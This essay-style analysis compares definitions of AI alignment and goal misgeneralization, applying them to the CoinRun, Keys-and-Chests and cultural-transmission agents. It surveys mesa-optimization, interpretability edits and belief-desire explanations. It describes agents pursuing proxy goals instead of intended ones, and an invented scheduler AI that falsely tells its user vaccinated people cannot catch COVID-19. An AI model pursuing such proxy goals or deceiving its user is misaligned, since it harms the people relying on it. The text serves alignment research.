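A model is "capable" of a task if people could tune it to perform the task well more quickly than they could train a new model from scratch. Shah and colleagues call this definition provisional. They require capability because they consider a model's inability to pursue the intended goal a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't include this requirement.

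For CoinRun, the best evidence of capability comes from ACE, the agent that Armstrong and colleagues let practise on levels with moved coins. ACE practised for only 1/2,000 as many steps as Langosco and colleagues used to train their agents. But it missed more than a quarter of the coins, so it is debatable whether it performed the task well. The CoinRun agent can already run, jump and dodge, and probably meets the condition.

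The Keys-and-Chests agent clearly meets this condition, since it opened chests throughout training and still opens them in the test. It is harder to tell whether its test behaviour is inconsistent with the intended goal. If it opens every chest after collecting spare keys, it has completed the task slowly, and "open chests" may still be one of its test goals. If it leaves a chest shut and chases the icons, "open chests" is no longer a test goal, and "collect every key in the maze" fits better.

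The capability condition matters most for the cultural-transmission agent, which seems to be poor at finding the order alone. Shah and colleagues describe its intended goal as navigating to rewarding points, and list its capabilities as traversing the environment and imitating another agent. Those capabilities are enough when the agent has a good partner, but with an anti-expert it would also have to discover the order itself, which Shah and colleagues don't list as a capability.

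A little tuning might teach MEDAL-ADR to find the correct order by itself. The agent navigates well, has a memory and receives its past reward as input, and a simpler agent from the same project did learn to find the order in a small, empty world. But MEDAL-ADR's designers kept its tasks hard enough for following to remain better than working alone, so tuning might have to teach it a new skill instead of redirecting one it already has. Neither Shah and colleagues nor the designers report trying this.

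The comparison with training from scratch is not very demanding when training from scratch fails completely, as it did for the agent that had no partner, because almost any success after tuning would then count as quick.

If tuning did fail, Shah and colleagues' condition would exclude one of their main examples. They could keep the example by choosing a more modest intended task, such as no longer following a partner who brings penalties. The agent can stop walking, so tuning would only have to teach it to stop in response to penalties. But Shah and colleagues say they wanted the agent to then explore and find the correct order, which is harder.

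Langosco and colleagues call the behaviour of the CoinRun and Keys-and-Chests agents goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues use the same term for the behaviour of the CoinRun and cultural-transmission agents. The qualifications in the table come from applying each definition's wording to the recorded behaviour.

| Definition | CoinRun | Keys and chests | Cultural transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
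| Hubinger's intent alignment, read literally | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Langosco and colleagues' goal misgeneralization | Yes | Yes, if the delayed or missing reward counts as low | Yes, if following counts as goal-directed |
| Shah and colleagues' goal misgeneralization | Probably | Yes when it chases icons, doubtful when it opens every chest | Depends on the intended task and on untested tuning |

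### Does everything have a goal?

Hubinger and colleagues concede that any system, even a brick or a bottle cap, arguably has a behavioural objective. One can always invent an objective that gives 1 if the system does what it does and 0 otherwise. A bottle cap achieves this objective perfectly in every situation, but knowing this is useless. One can invent such an objective for the CoinRun network too. If "its goal is whatever it does" counts as an explanation, a motivational definition adds nothing to a list of the agent's actions.

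The usual reply is that a goal has to be simpler than the behaviour it explains. One version of Orseau and colleagues' test gives each description a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The bottle cap's objective contains a full description of what the bottle cap does, so it can't be much shorter than the device description. By contrast, "Win at Go" is far shorter than the weights of AlphaGo's network.

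This reply depends on how we weigh the two kinds of description. Orseau and colleagues discuss a version that also penalizes devices for long computations. Because it does not penalize the planning in a goal description, everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$ for goals, which doubles the penalty for length. The adjustment is reasonable, but it shows that the line between agents and devices depends partly on the observer's choices. They accept this and describe their definition as relative.

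In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer a causal definition of agency that treats bottle caps differently. Under this definition, an agent would adapt if its actions had different consequences. *Discovering Agents*, a post about the same work, gives the example of a rock that happens to be the ideal size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe. The rock isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider.

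By this standard, a trained policy may not be an agent at all. The post counts the training process in *Discovering Agents* as the agent, because most reinforcement learning agents would change their policy only if someone retrained them in a different environment. The CoinRun network fits this description, since it keeps running to the right after the coin has moved. Someone who accepted both this account of agency and a motivational definition of alignment might conclude that the network has no goal, and so is neither aligned nor misaligned. The cultural-transmission agent is harder to classify, because it adapts to a new order in each episode when a partner demonstrates it.

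### Bad players and strange goals

Members of the CoinRun team raised a related problem in 2021. If inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a system always acts optimally, it will find an objective that the system achieves perfectly for any behaviour, so no failure can be attributed to lack of skill. It would infer, for example, that the cultural-transmission agent with the upside-down view gets stuck because being stuck is its goal.

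If the method allows for mistakes, an observer can infer that the flipped agent wants to visit the spheres and is failing. But the observer then has to decide which behaviour is a mistake and which reflects an unusual preference. In the invented level with one chest left, a detour showed that the agent valued a spare key at more than a tenth of a chest, but only if the agent was choosing well. An agent that valued only chests but chose routes badly could have made the same detour.

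The CoinRun researchers concluded that failures lie on a spectrum from lost abilities to wrong goals, but they still found the distinction useful. They thought it more natural to say that their agents had learned to navigate levels and were heading for the wrong place than to say that they had failed to learn the skill of pursuing coins.

Changing the conditions can make either a goal or a fault the more plausible explanation of an agent's behaviour. If an agent reaches the same kind of place from many starting points and around many obstacles, a goal is the simpler explanation, because a fault would have to produce the same result by coincidence each time. The CoinRun agent passes this test. The flipped agent could be tested the same way, by moving its starting point and the obstacles. Shah and colleagues require the attributed goal to be a non-trivial task on which the model gets a near-optimal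 score, so getting stuck would not seem to qualify.

### Whether a reward function can represent a goal

Lauro Langosco has since called his team's formal definition flawed, because a reward function may be the wrong way to represent a goal. The definition's reward function assigns numbers to the game's states and actions, but a goal can concern things outside the game. For example, someone who plays CoinRun to impress a friend has a goal that no function of coins, walls and jumps can express. Langosco also doubts that it makes sense to extend a reward function beyond the situations in training. But he says that every other definition he knows of has similarly serious flaws.

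The first worry is less serious for these agents than for a system that knows about the wider world, because coins, keys and spheres are part of the games and the networks trained only on those games. Shah and colleagues' definition also avoids the formal problem, because it doesn't require a task to be a function of the game's states.

Even so, the Keys-and-Chests agent shows that the problem can arise in a small game. When it chases the key icons, it is pursuing something on the screen but outside the maze. A reward function based on positions in the maze cannot represent touching an icon, so it can only approximate this goal, for instance by rewarding the agent for being near the top right corner. The intentional stance describes the behaviour more naturally because it includes beliefs as well as desires. On this description, the agent wants keys and mistakes the icons for keys. Part of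 the failure is then a false belief, but an observer who infers only a reward function would attribute all of it to a wrong goal.

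## Judging by what is inside the network

A realist about goals holds that an agent's goal is a state inside the agent that represents an outcome and helps to select actions, rather than whatever best explains its behaviour. The agent is aligned if that state represents the outcome its designers intended.

The definition covers only things that both represent something and select actions. A network's record of where the coin is would not qualify if the network never used it to select an action. A spring that pushed the character to the right would not qualify either, because it would affect the character's movements without representing anything.

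### Search over an inner objective

Hubinger and colleagues give the strictest version. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective function that it explicitly represents internally. A route planner that compares many routes and picks the shortest is an optimizer. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it reliably keeps water in, because its designer did all the searching.

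Training is also a search through a network's possible settings for ones that earn more reward. The network it finds may simply react to its input, or it may run a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call a network that does this kind of search a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". The objective it uses in its search is its inner objective, or mesa-objective. Training uses the base objective to choose between networks, and for these agents that objective is expected reward. Programmers specify only the base objective. The inner objective is whatever training found that gave good results.

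In their example, an agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red. If its inner objective is to reach something red, then in a maze with blue doors and red objects, it will skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

Inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the inner objective and the base objective, and outer alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. In the three games, the reward closely matches the programmers' intention, so if the agents have wrong objectives, the failure is one of inner alignment. In 2020, Hubinger restated inner alignment as a property of a network. Under his definition, a mesa-optimizer is inner aligned if the optimal policy for its inner objective is impact aligned with the base objective, meaning that the policy does nothing bad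 by the standard of the reward.

Both versions apply only to a network that runs a search, and nobody has shown that any of these three does. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization, and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. The CoinRun and Keys-and-Chests networks choose each action in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, so they have little capacity to generate and compare plans. MEDAL-ADR, the cultural-transmission agent, has more capacity because it has a memory, and Hubinger and colleagues cite research in which networks with memory learned optimization algorithms.

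*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides some evidence from a different agent that training can produce planning. The agent is a network with no built-in planning procedure that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The researchers trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on the network's internal activity, and the probes could decode which squares the agent would later step on and which way it would push each box. That network has a memory and does three rounds of computation before every move, so it is a poor guide to what the CoinRun network can do. A decoded plan is also evidence of search, not proof, because a network might hold a plan without having compared it with others.

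### Why "no verdict" differs from "misaligned"

The strict version therefore gives no verdict on the three agents. A network with no inner objective is neither inner aligned nor inner misaligned. The CoinRun agent still fails, since it runs past the coin whether or not it searches. In Hubinger's scheme, this is a failure of objective robustness, and inner misalignment is only one possible cause of such failures.

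If someone did find a search in one of the networks, the same reasoning would apply as for the behavioural objective. A CoinRun network that scored plans by how far right they ended would be inner misaligned, and so would a MEDAL-ADR network that scored plans by how close they kept the agent to its partner.

Some people use "inner misalignment" more broadly, for any case where an agent's abilities carry over to new situations but its objective does not. In that sense, one could call all three agents inner misaligned without looking inside them. The term then means much the same as "goal misgeneralization" and does not describe how the network works.

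The strict version may also exclude too much. Hubinger has said he would probably count humans as mesa-optimizers, though not as central examples. If the definition fits people only loosely, a network's failure to meet it is weak evidence that the network has no goals. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

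### Representation with a causal role

A looser version doesn't require search, only a representation with the right causal role. To test for one, researchers look for activity inside the network that varies with the outcome, such as the location of an object, and then change that activity without changing the input. If the agent acts as if the object had moved, the representation helps determine its actions.

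*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the internals of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. This network is not one of the three agents, but it came from the same project as the CoinRun and Keys-and-Chests agents. In training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 region in the top right corner.

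Mini and colleagues first studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner forked. The agent went to the cheese in roughly 71 per cent of them. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted its choice with 82 per cent accuracy. They concluded that the network pursues several goals and that its surroundings affect which one it pursues.

They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It contains 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. In eleven channels, the active spot followed the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the most likely action at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases. When the other maze had its cheese in the same place, the action changed in only 11 per cent, so most of the effect came from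 the cheese's location.

Changing one number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze. This didn't work for every location, and moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit. The network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

This network has the intended goal, at least in part, under the looser definition. It also has a tendency to go to the corner, although Mini and colleagues located internal activity only for the cheese and inferred this tendency from behaviour. Whether to call such a network aligned depends on how often it goes to the cheese rather than the corner, so the verdict depends on the range of mazes chosen, as it does under a dispositional definition.

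### What the CoinRun critic values and what the actor does

Langosco and colleagues compared the CoinRun agent's actor, which chooses actions, with its critic, which estimates future reward. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

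In training, a high estimate at the end of the level was always correct, so the critic could be accurate there without detecting the coin. The researchers also calculated how much each part of the image influenced the estimate. The end wall scored at least as high as the coin, though they caution that the coin may still have had some effect.

They then replaced the end wall with one that the character could pass through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would be in training. An actor that pursued what the critic valued would have stopped there, or gone back after passing through. But the character kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. If the trials were independent, the true rate of stopping is unlikely to be above about 2.6 per cent.

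The experiment suggests that the actor learned to move right rather than to move to the wall. Langosco and colleagues say that the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", since the critic was already using the wall as a proxy for the coin.

In ordinary levels the wall was solid and touching the coin ended the episode, so neither the actor nor the critic was trained on the area beyond the wall. Training therefore did little to make them agree about it. Their disagreement there doesn't show that they disagreed in training, where running right and heading for the wall led to the same place.

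### Which component holds the goal?

The critic fits one half of the realist's definition and the actor fits the other. The critic responds to something like an outcome, being at the end of the level, but the agent doesn't use its estimates to select actions after training. The actor selects actions, but moving right is a direction, not an outcome, and the actor may not represent any place it is trying to reach.

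It is also debatable whether the critic's estimate expresses a goal. The estimate predicts reward, so a high value beside a wall with no coin could reflect a false belief about where reward comes from.

The table applies the definition to each possible answer. Langosco and colleagues report the disagreement between the components but do not use it to judge whether the agent is aligned.

| Where the goal is | What the goal would be | Verdict |
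|---|---|---|
| In the actor | Moving right | Misaligned, if a direction can count as an outcome |
| In the critic | Being next to the end wall | Misaligned |
| In the two together | No single goal, because they conflict beyond the wall | Misaligned, since neither favours the coin |
| In neither | None | No verdict |

The actor seems the better candidate, because a goal is supposed to explain what an agent does. But anyone who chooses it has to accept that "further right than now" is enough to count as an outcome. If the network must instead represent a place or object, the last row applies unless further experiments find such a representation.

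The layers that the actor and critic share could also contain a representation of the coin that neither component uses much.

### Coins, walls and saws in another CoinRun network

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already examined a different CoinRun network, which they trained for about 2 billion steps on the original version of the game. They found features in one of its layers that responded to coins, walls, enemies and buzzsaws. The coin feature raised the critic's estimate, and a curved yellow-brown shape in the background once looked enough like a coin to raise it from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step.

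Members of the CoinRun team later tested the published network on levels where the coin had been moved. The network ignored the coin unless the coin was in its path as it moved right. A network can therefore detect coins, and its critic can respond to them, without its actor seeking them.

The team also used Hilton and colleagues' tools to see what the network detected in these levels. The coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate of future reward. No feature responded only to coins, but several responded to coins and other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground. The test levels came from a slightly different version of the game, so the coin's position was not the only change. The results also don't show whether the network detected moved coins less well or detected them but gave them less weight.

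Hilton and colleagues did edit the network's weights, but to make it blind to a hazard, buzzsaws, rather than to coins. The share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while failures from other causes barely changed. When they left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, the share was 32.20 per cent. By this measure, the edit removed about 39 per cent of the network's ability to avoid buzzsaws, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. Editing a coin feature in the same way would show how much the actor relies on it.

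### Inside the other two agents

A search found no studies of the Keys-and-Chests network's internals. The cheese network is the closest relative that researchers have examined. Its cheese-tracking channels make it plausible that the Keys-and-Chests network tracks keys and chests in a similar way, but this is a guess.

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes a classifier trained to tell from the memory of MEDAL-ADR's network, recorded over 200 episodes, whether the expert bot was present. The classifier relied almost entirely on a few neurons, which the paper calls social neurons. An agent trained without the attention loss, the extra objective of predicting where the bot is, had no such neurons.

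The designers then replaced the activity of the social neurons with random values and tested the classifier on the altered activity. They did not use it to control the agent, so the test shows where the network stores information about the agent's partner, but not whether the agent uses that information when following the partner.

The designers also found a "goal neuron" that becomes active when the agent enters a sphere and stays active while it remains inside, even if the sphere brings no reward. When the agent was alone, the neuron's activity was weaker if the sphere brought a penalty or if the agent had just visited it. In an episode with an unreliable bot, a penalty no longer weakened the neuron's activity. They suggest that the neuron anticipates reward.

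Given what happened with the anti-expert, the neuron's activity would fit a network that predicts reward wherever its partner goes, and continues to predict it after being penalized. But the evidence comes from a few plotted episodes, and the neuron might only register that the agent is inside a sphere. The designers did not alter the neuron to see whether the agent's behavior changed, so its causal role is unknown, and there is no verdict yet on MEDAL-ADR under the looser definition.

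*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a small agent that has to work out from feedback which shapes belong in which buckets. It tries one rule and switches if the feedback contradicts it, which is roughly what MEDAL-ADR fails to do when its partner is an anti-expert. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features matched particular actions under particular rules. If MEDAL-ADR has no comparable features, that would suggest it never learned to use penalties to question what its partner shows it.

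### Motives in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers another source of evidence. *ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models in 150 scenarios where an AI system's interests or task conflict with people's. One measure, Task Success Rate, counts only whether the final outcome was good for people. For another, Alignment Success Rate, a second language model judges mainly whether the tested model's written reasoning puts people first, and secondarily its actions.

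The two measures can differ. In scenarios about scarce resources, GPT-4o-mini reached a good outcome 23 per cent of the time, but the judge considered it aligned 40 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues explain that a model may intend to help but fail because it plans poorly. Judging a model by its intention is close to a motivational definition, and here it assumes that the written reasoning reflects what produced the action.

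None of this is possible for the three game-playing agents, which produce only movements, so a judge would have to rely on their behaviour and internal activity. Researchers may want to examine internal activity even in a language model, which can write. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that navigates a grid. Probes recovered a rough internal map with the positions of the model and its goal, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with that map. The researchers conclude that behavioural tests alone are not enough to describe how an agent represents and pursues its objectives.

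### Are there only heuristics?

A sceptic can object that small networks may contain only heuristics, such as "jump if there is a gap ahead" and "otherwise press right", in which case there would be no goal inside them to identify. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about plants, which follow rules that evolution selected but don't try to achieve anything.

This may be true of the CoinRun actor, but it is a claim about how the network works, which experiments can test. Both parts of the looser definition also come in degrees. Activity can track an object more or less closely, and altering that activity can change the agent's actions more or less often. For example, the cheese-tracking channels only partly controlled where the cheese network went.

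The sceptic might answer that a heuristic could pass the same test. A network with the rule "turn towards anything yellow" would respond to an edit that moved a yellow object, and few people would say that it had a goal. Researchers can address this objection by checking whether a single representation leads to different actions in different surroundings. Editing the cheese network's activity often led the agent along whatever path the walls allowed, which takes more than one fixed reaction. How much flexibility a goal requires is still a matter of choice, so some networks will remain borderline even if researchers understand them fully.

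### Interventions that would settle each case

For CoinRun, the most useful experiment would record how the shared layers respond to a coin in its usual place, then insert that response at the position of a moved coin. If the character then went to the coin, the network would have a coin-seeking goal, and its mistake would be a failure to recognize coins in unfamiliar places. If the character ran past the coin, the actor would have no such goal, or only a very weak one.

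A second edit could test whether the actor instead represents a place to reach or has only a direction to move in. Researchers could take the network activity that normally marks the end wall and insert it at the positions for the left side of the image. If the character turned back, it would be heading for a place that the network represents. If it continued to the right, it would have only a direction, and a strict realist would say that it has no goal to judge.

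In Keys-and-Chests, when the agent holds a key and only one chest is left, researchers could strengthen the network activity that represents the keys it holds and see whether it stops collecting spares. If it went straight to the chest, it would be treating keys as a means, and would have collected spares because it failed to register that it had enough. If it kept collecting keys however much that activity was strengthened, it would be pursuing keys for their own sake, and would be at least partly misaligned under this definition.

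For MEDAL-ADR, researchers could first set the social neurons to their "partner absent" pattern while the anti-expert is in view. If the agent stopped following, that would show that these neurons help cause it to follow, but not whether it follows for the sake of following or because it expects reward. To test that, researchers could record the network's response to a penalty when the agent is alone, then insert that response while the agent is following the anti-expert. An agent that seeks the right spheres should then leave its partner, while one whose goal is to stay with the partner should keep following. The result would be hard to interpret if the agent just stopped moving, since it has little skill at finding the order alone.

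## Judging by whether the agent is trying to do what its designers want

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI system A as aligned with a person H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition depends on the agent's attitude to a person, and an agent could represent the coin and pursue it without any idea that its designers want it to.

His model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be aligned, because the definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Learning everything about H would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned.

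In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Whether A is trying to do what H wants depends on how one reads "what H wants". On the de dicto reading, A is aligned if it wants whatever H wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is. On the de re reading, A must want the particular thing H actually wants, which is oranges. The table adds two invented assistants to Christiano's.

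| Assistant | De dicto | De re |
|---|---|---|
| Buys apples for H, thinking that H likes them | Aligned | Not aligned |
| Buys oranges only because the assistant likes oranges | Not aligned | Aligned |
| Tries to buy the oranges H wants, but the shop has sold out | Aligned | Aligned |

Both readings excuse a mistake about the shop. Only the de dicto reading excuses a mistake about what H wants.

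Christiano prefers the de dicto reading, though he calls the de re reading defensible. The de re reading would make finding out what H likes part of alignment, and he thinks many of the problems this adds are much less urgent and need different techniques.

Hubinger uses "intent alignment" for a different notion, based on the behavioural objective. The forum post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* objects that this defines intent by what the system brings about, and proposes using the inner objective instead. A commenter replies that people couldn't act intentionally if doing so required an inner objective of that strict kind.

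### Agents that have never heard of their designers

Christiano did not discuss the three agents, and the researchers who tested them did not use his definition, so the verdicts here come from applying his wording.

On the de dicto reading, none of the agents qualifies as aligned. The CoinRun and Keys-and-Chests networks receive images of a game that don't show a designer. The cultural-transmission agent learned to keep track of its partner, but the partner is a scripted bot, and nobody has found anything in the network that represents what a person wants. All three agents already failed to meet this definition in training, when they were performing well, and an agent that collected every coin wherever it was would also fail to meet it.

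The definition may not apply to these three agents, just as a stone is neither honest nor dishonest. Christiano's post supports this reading, saying that if an assistant can't recognize or communicate with its operator, it may not be meaningful to ask whether the two are aligned. If we instead called all three agents misaligned, we would have to say the same of a flawless coin-collector and a pocket calculator, and the definition couldn't distinguish a good game-playing agent from a bad one.

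Shah and colleagues give an invented example of a system that might fall within the definition's scope. An AI scheduler learns before the COVID-19 pandemic that Alice meets her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic it knows that she prefers video calls, but it still pushes restaurants and tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. The scheduler is misaligned on the de dicto reading because it represents Alice's wishes and works against them, so ignorance doesn't explain its behavior. Nothing like this is known to happen in the three agents, so it seems better to treat them as outside the scope of the de dicto reading than to call them misaligned.

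### One action, two explanations

The de re reading can apply to an agent that knows nothing about its designers, because it requires only that the agent want the coin, the opened chests or the correct order.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a belief as a representation of how the world is, and a desire as a representation of an outcome to bring about or a ranking of possible outcomes. Behaviour depends on both. Someone who walks to a closed bakery may want bread and believe the shop is open, or may know it is shut and want the walk. The behaviour of each of the three agents can similarly be explained by different combinations of beliefs and desires.

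| Agent | Wrong desire: misaligned | Right desire, wrong belief: aligned |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Wants to go right | Wants the coin and expects it at the right-hand end |
| Keys and chests | Wants keys for themselves | Wants open chests and thinks it needs more keys |
| Cultural transmission | Wants to do what its partner does | Wants the right order and trusts its partner too much |

The verdicts are opposite because the definition excuses honest mistakes.

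The invented level with one chest left shows how exactly the two explanations can trade off. A detour for a spare key was worth making there if the key was worth more than a tenth of a chest. Let $k$ be how much the agent values a key for itself, and let $p$ be the probability, in its view, that the key will open a further chest. Ignoring the time needed to reach that chest, the agent makes the detour if

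$$k + p > 0.10$$

An agent that wants keys and knows that it needs no more ($k = 0.2$, $p = 0$) fetches the key, and so does an agent that wants only chests but overestimates how many are left ($k = 0$, $p = 0.2$).

More observation doesn't automatically help. A commenter on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* describes a proof that an experimenter who could vary an agent's environment at will could recover its reward function, apart from its scale and starting point. The commenter notes that the proof assumes the agent's policy is optimal in every environment. An agent with a false belief about where the coin is does not act optimally, so the proof doesn't cover it. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), a survey, mentions a proposal to model an agent's desires by simulating a reinforcement learner with hypothesised beliefs and desires together. But this can't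 distinguish between pairs of beliefs and desires that predict the same behaviour. To do that, an experiment has to change what the agent believes without changing its desires.

Retraining the agent would not do this, since it could change both. The CoinRun and Keys-and-Chests agents have no memory, so the experimenter can change only the picture.

### Keys as means and keys as ends

Langosco and colleagues classify the Keys-and-Chests failure as one of "instrumental goals", meaning the agent learned to pursue something useful only as a means to the intended goal.

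The philosopher Patrick Butlin explains how training can make a means attractive. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, the method adjusts the estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward just received, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $Q(s',a')$ is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. Suppose opening a chest pays 1, and the agent can open one immediately after picking up a key. The estimate for opening the chest rises towards 1. Picking up the key pays nothing, but it leads to a situation where an action worth 1 is available, so its estimate rises towards 0.999. The Keys-and-Chests agent learned by a different method, but its critic passes credit back to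 earlier actions in a similar way.

In training, nearly every key led to a chest, which justified the high value the network gave to keys. In the test, half the keys led to nothing, but the network could no longer change. One can describe the high value it still gave to keys as an outdated prediction that keys lead to chests, or as a liking for keys.

Another comment on *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* suggests a way to choose between the two descriptions. The more a thing's value changes when other things change, the more it is valued as a means rather than an end. Researchers could apply this by placing an agent that holds one key between a chest and a spare key, and varying only the number of unopened chests in the maze. If the agent detoured to the spare key less often when only one chest remained, it would be treating keys as a means, and its mistake would be to overestimate how many it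 needed. If it detoured just as often, it would be valuing keys for themselves. A fixed belief that more chests are coming, whatever the agent sees, could also explain the second result, but it would have the same effect as a desire for keys.

In some episodes, the agent chased the key icons on its display. This seems to be evidence against the view that it sought keys as a means of opening chests. An agent that wanted chests and held several keys should have gone to the remaining chest.

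A single perceptual mistake could excuse the icon-chasing, though. The icons are the agent's only sign that it holds any keys. If it misread them as keys lying in the maze, it would "believe" both that there were keys in the top right corner and that it had none. An agent that wanted to open a chest would then be right to fetch a key first. This doesn't explain the more common detours to real keys, since an agent that always misread the icons would hardly have learned to open chests.

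Researchers could test this by training new agents whose held keys appear as a plain coloured bar. If these agents collected spare keys but never got stuck in front of the display, the original agent probably chased the icons because it misread them. If the new agents also left the last chest shut and wandered about looking for keys, the icons were not the cause of that behaviour, and a desire for keys would be more likely. Because the test would use new networks, it would give only indirect evidence about the original.

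### What could excuse the CoinRun agent?

If the CoinRun agent is trying to get the coin, it must have a false belief that leads it to run past one in plain view. The obvious candidate is that it expects the coin at the right-hand end and doesn't recognize one elsewhere. This fits its behaviour in ordinary test levels and the finding that hiding the coin made almost no difference.

The belief fits less well with the test in which the character ran straight through the end wall. An agent that expected the coin just to the left of that wall should have stopped there.

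One can rescue the excuse by changing the belief to "the coin is always further right". An agent with no memory can't notice that it has looked everywhere else, so it might hold this belief at every step. But then it would keep the belief even with a coin beside it, or at the end of the level with no coin in sight. "It wants the coin and believes, whatever it sees, that the coin is further right" predicts the same movements as "it wants to go right", so the first is just a longer way of saying the second. The excuse is possible, but no known behaviour supports it.

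A mirrored level could provide some support. The character would start in the middle, with the usual end wall on the left, and researchers would run the level with and without a coin beside that wall.

- If the character went left only when the coin was there, it would want the coin, and its failure in the original test would come from not recognizing coins in unfamiliar surroundings. On the de re reading it would be aligned.
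- If it went left in both versions, it would want to reach the wall.
- If it went right in both, the simplest explanation would still be that it wants to go right.

The last result would be the least conclusive, because the agent might not recognize a mirrored wall.

### Trust in a bad guide

The cultural-transmission agent has a better excuse, because its task required it to learn from someone else. The correct order is hidden and changes from game to game, so the agent can't want a particular sequence of colours from the start. It can only want to follow whichever order is right, so even the de re reading of the designers' wish includes a narrower de dicto desire. If the agent has that desire and the anti-expert misleads it about the order, its mistake is like that of the assistant who went to a shop that had sold out.

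After its partner leaves, the cultural-transmission agent keeps visiting the spheres in the order it was shown, which would be pointless if it only wanted to be near its partner. It might still want to copy its partner, whether or not the partner is present.

The penalties count against misplaced trust, since the agent receives them as an input and keeps following. How much they count depends on how strong the trust was. Suppose the agent begins by thinking there is a one-in-a-million chance that its partner is an anti-expert. Suppose also that behind a good partner it would blunder into a wrong sphere on 5 per cent of visits, while behind an anti-expert every visit after the first brings a penalty. Each penalty then multiplies the odds of an anti-expert by 20:

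| Penalties in a row | Probability that the partner is an anti-expert |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.98 |

(These numbers are invented.) Even an agent that started nearly certain of its partner should therefore have doubted that partner after half a dozen penalties.

If the starting probability is zero, however, no number of penalties will raise it. The agent never met an anti-expert in training, so nothing there pushed the network to allow for one. When the partner was always right, a penalty in its presence usually meant that the agent had made a mistake and should follow more closely. The agent may even have learned this, in which case it would trust the anti-expert more after being penalized for following it.

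It is debatable whether such stubborn trust is an honest mistake. Christiano expects an aligned system to judge when it is uncertain enough to ask for clarification, but he also allows that it may judge this badly. By that generous standard, failing to doubt a partner would be excusable too. But if an agent keeps trusting its partner despite every penalty, its trust becomes as hard to distinguish from a desire to copy as the CoinRun agent's supposed belief is from a desire to go right.

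In one episode, the agent kept following a bot that switched to a wrong route halfway through. The agent had already earned rewards for the correct order and could have remembered it, so misplaced trust explains its behavior only if it trusted the bot over its own experience. That makes misplaced trust a less plausible explanation, though the evidence is from a single episode.

A cleaner experiment would use a partner that shows the correct order and then walks around without entering any sphere, so the agent never sees a wrong order that it might believe. If the agent then left the partner and carried on with the spheres, that would be good evidence that it wants the right order and follows others to find it. If it instead followed the partner past spheres it knew how to use, a desire to do what the partner does would explain this much better than trust in the partner's knowledge of the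 order.

### Are "belief" and "desire" the wrong words?

One objection is that the agents are too simple to have beliefs or desires, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two went wrong.

Several accounts of agency support the objection. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) says the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) require an agent's actions to be grounded in beliefs and desires, to be coherent, and to follow from a model of the world. Nobody has shown that any of the three networks has such a model and uses it to choose actions. The CoinRun network turns one picture into one action, and there may be nothing more to say about its motives than that it learned to press right.

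The case for the vocabulary begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, which Butlin sets out and then amends. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. A state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and learning connects that state to pecking because of this correlation. For Dretske, when the bird is then in that state, it "believes" that there are red pellets in front of it. A thermostat has no such beliefs, because its designer made the connection and it learned nothing.

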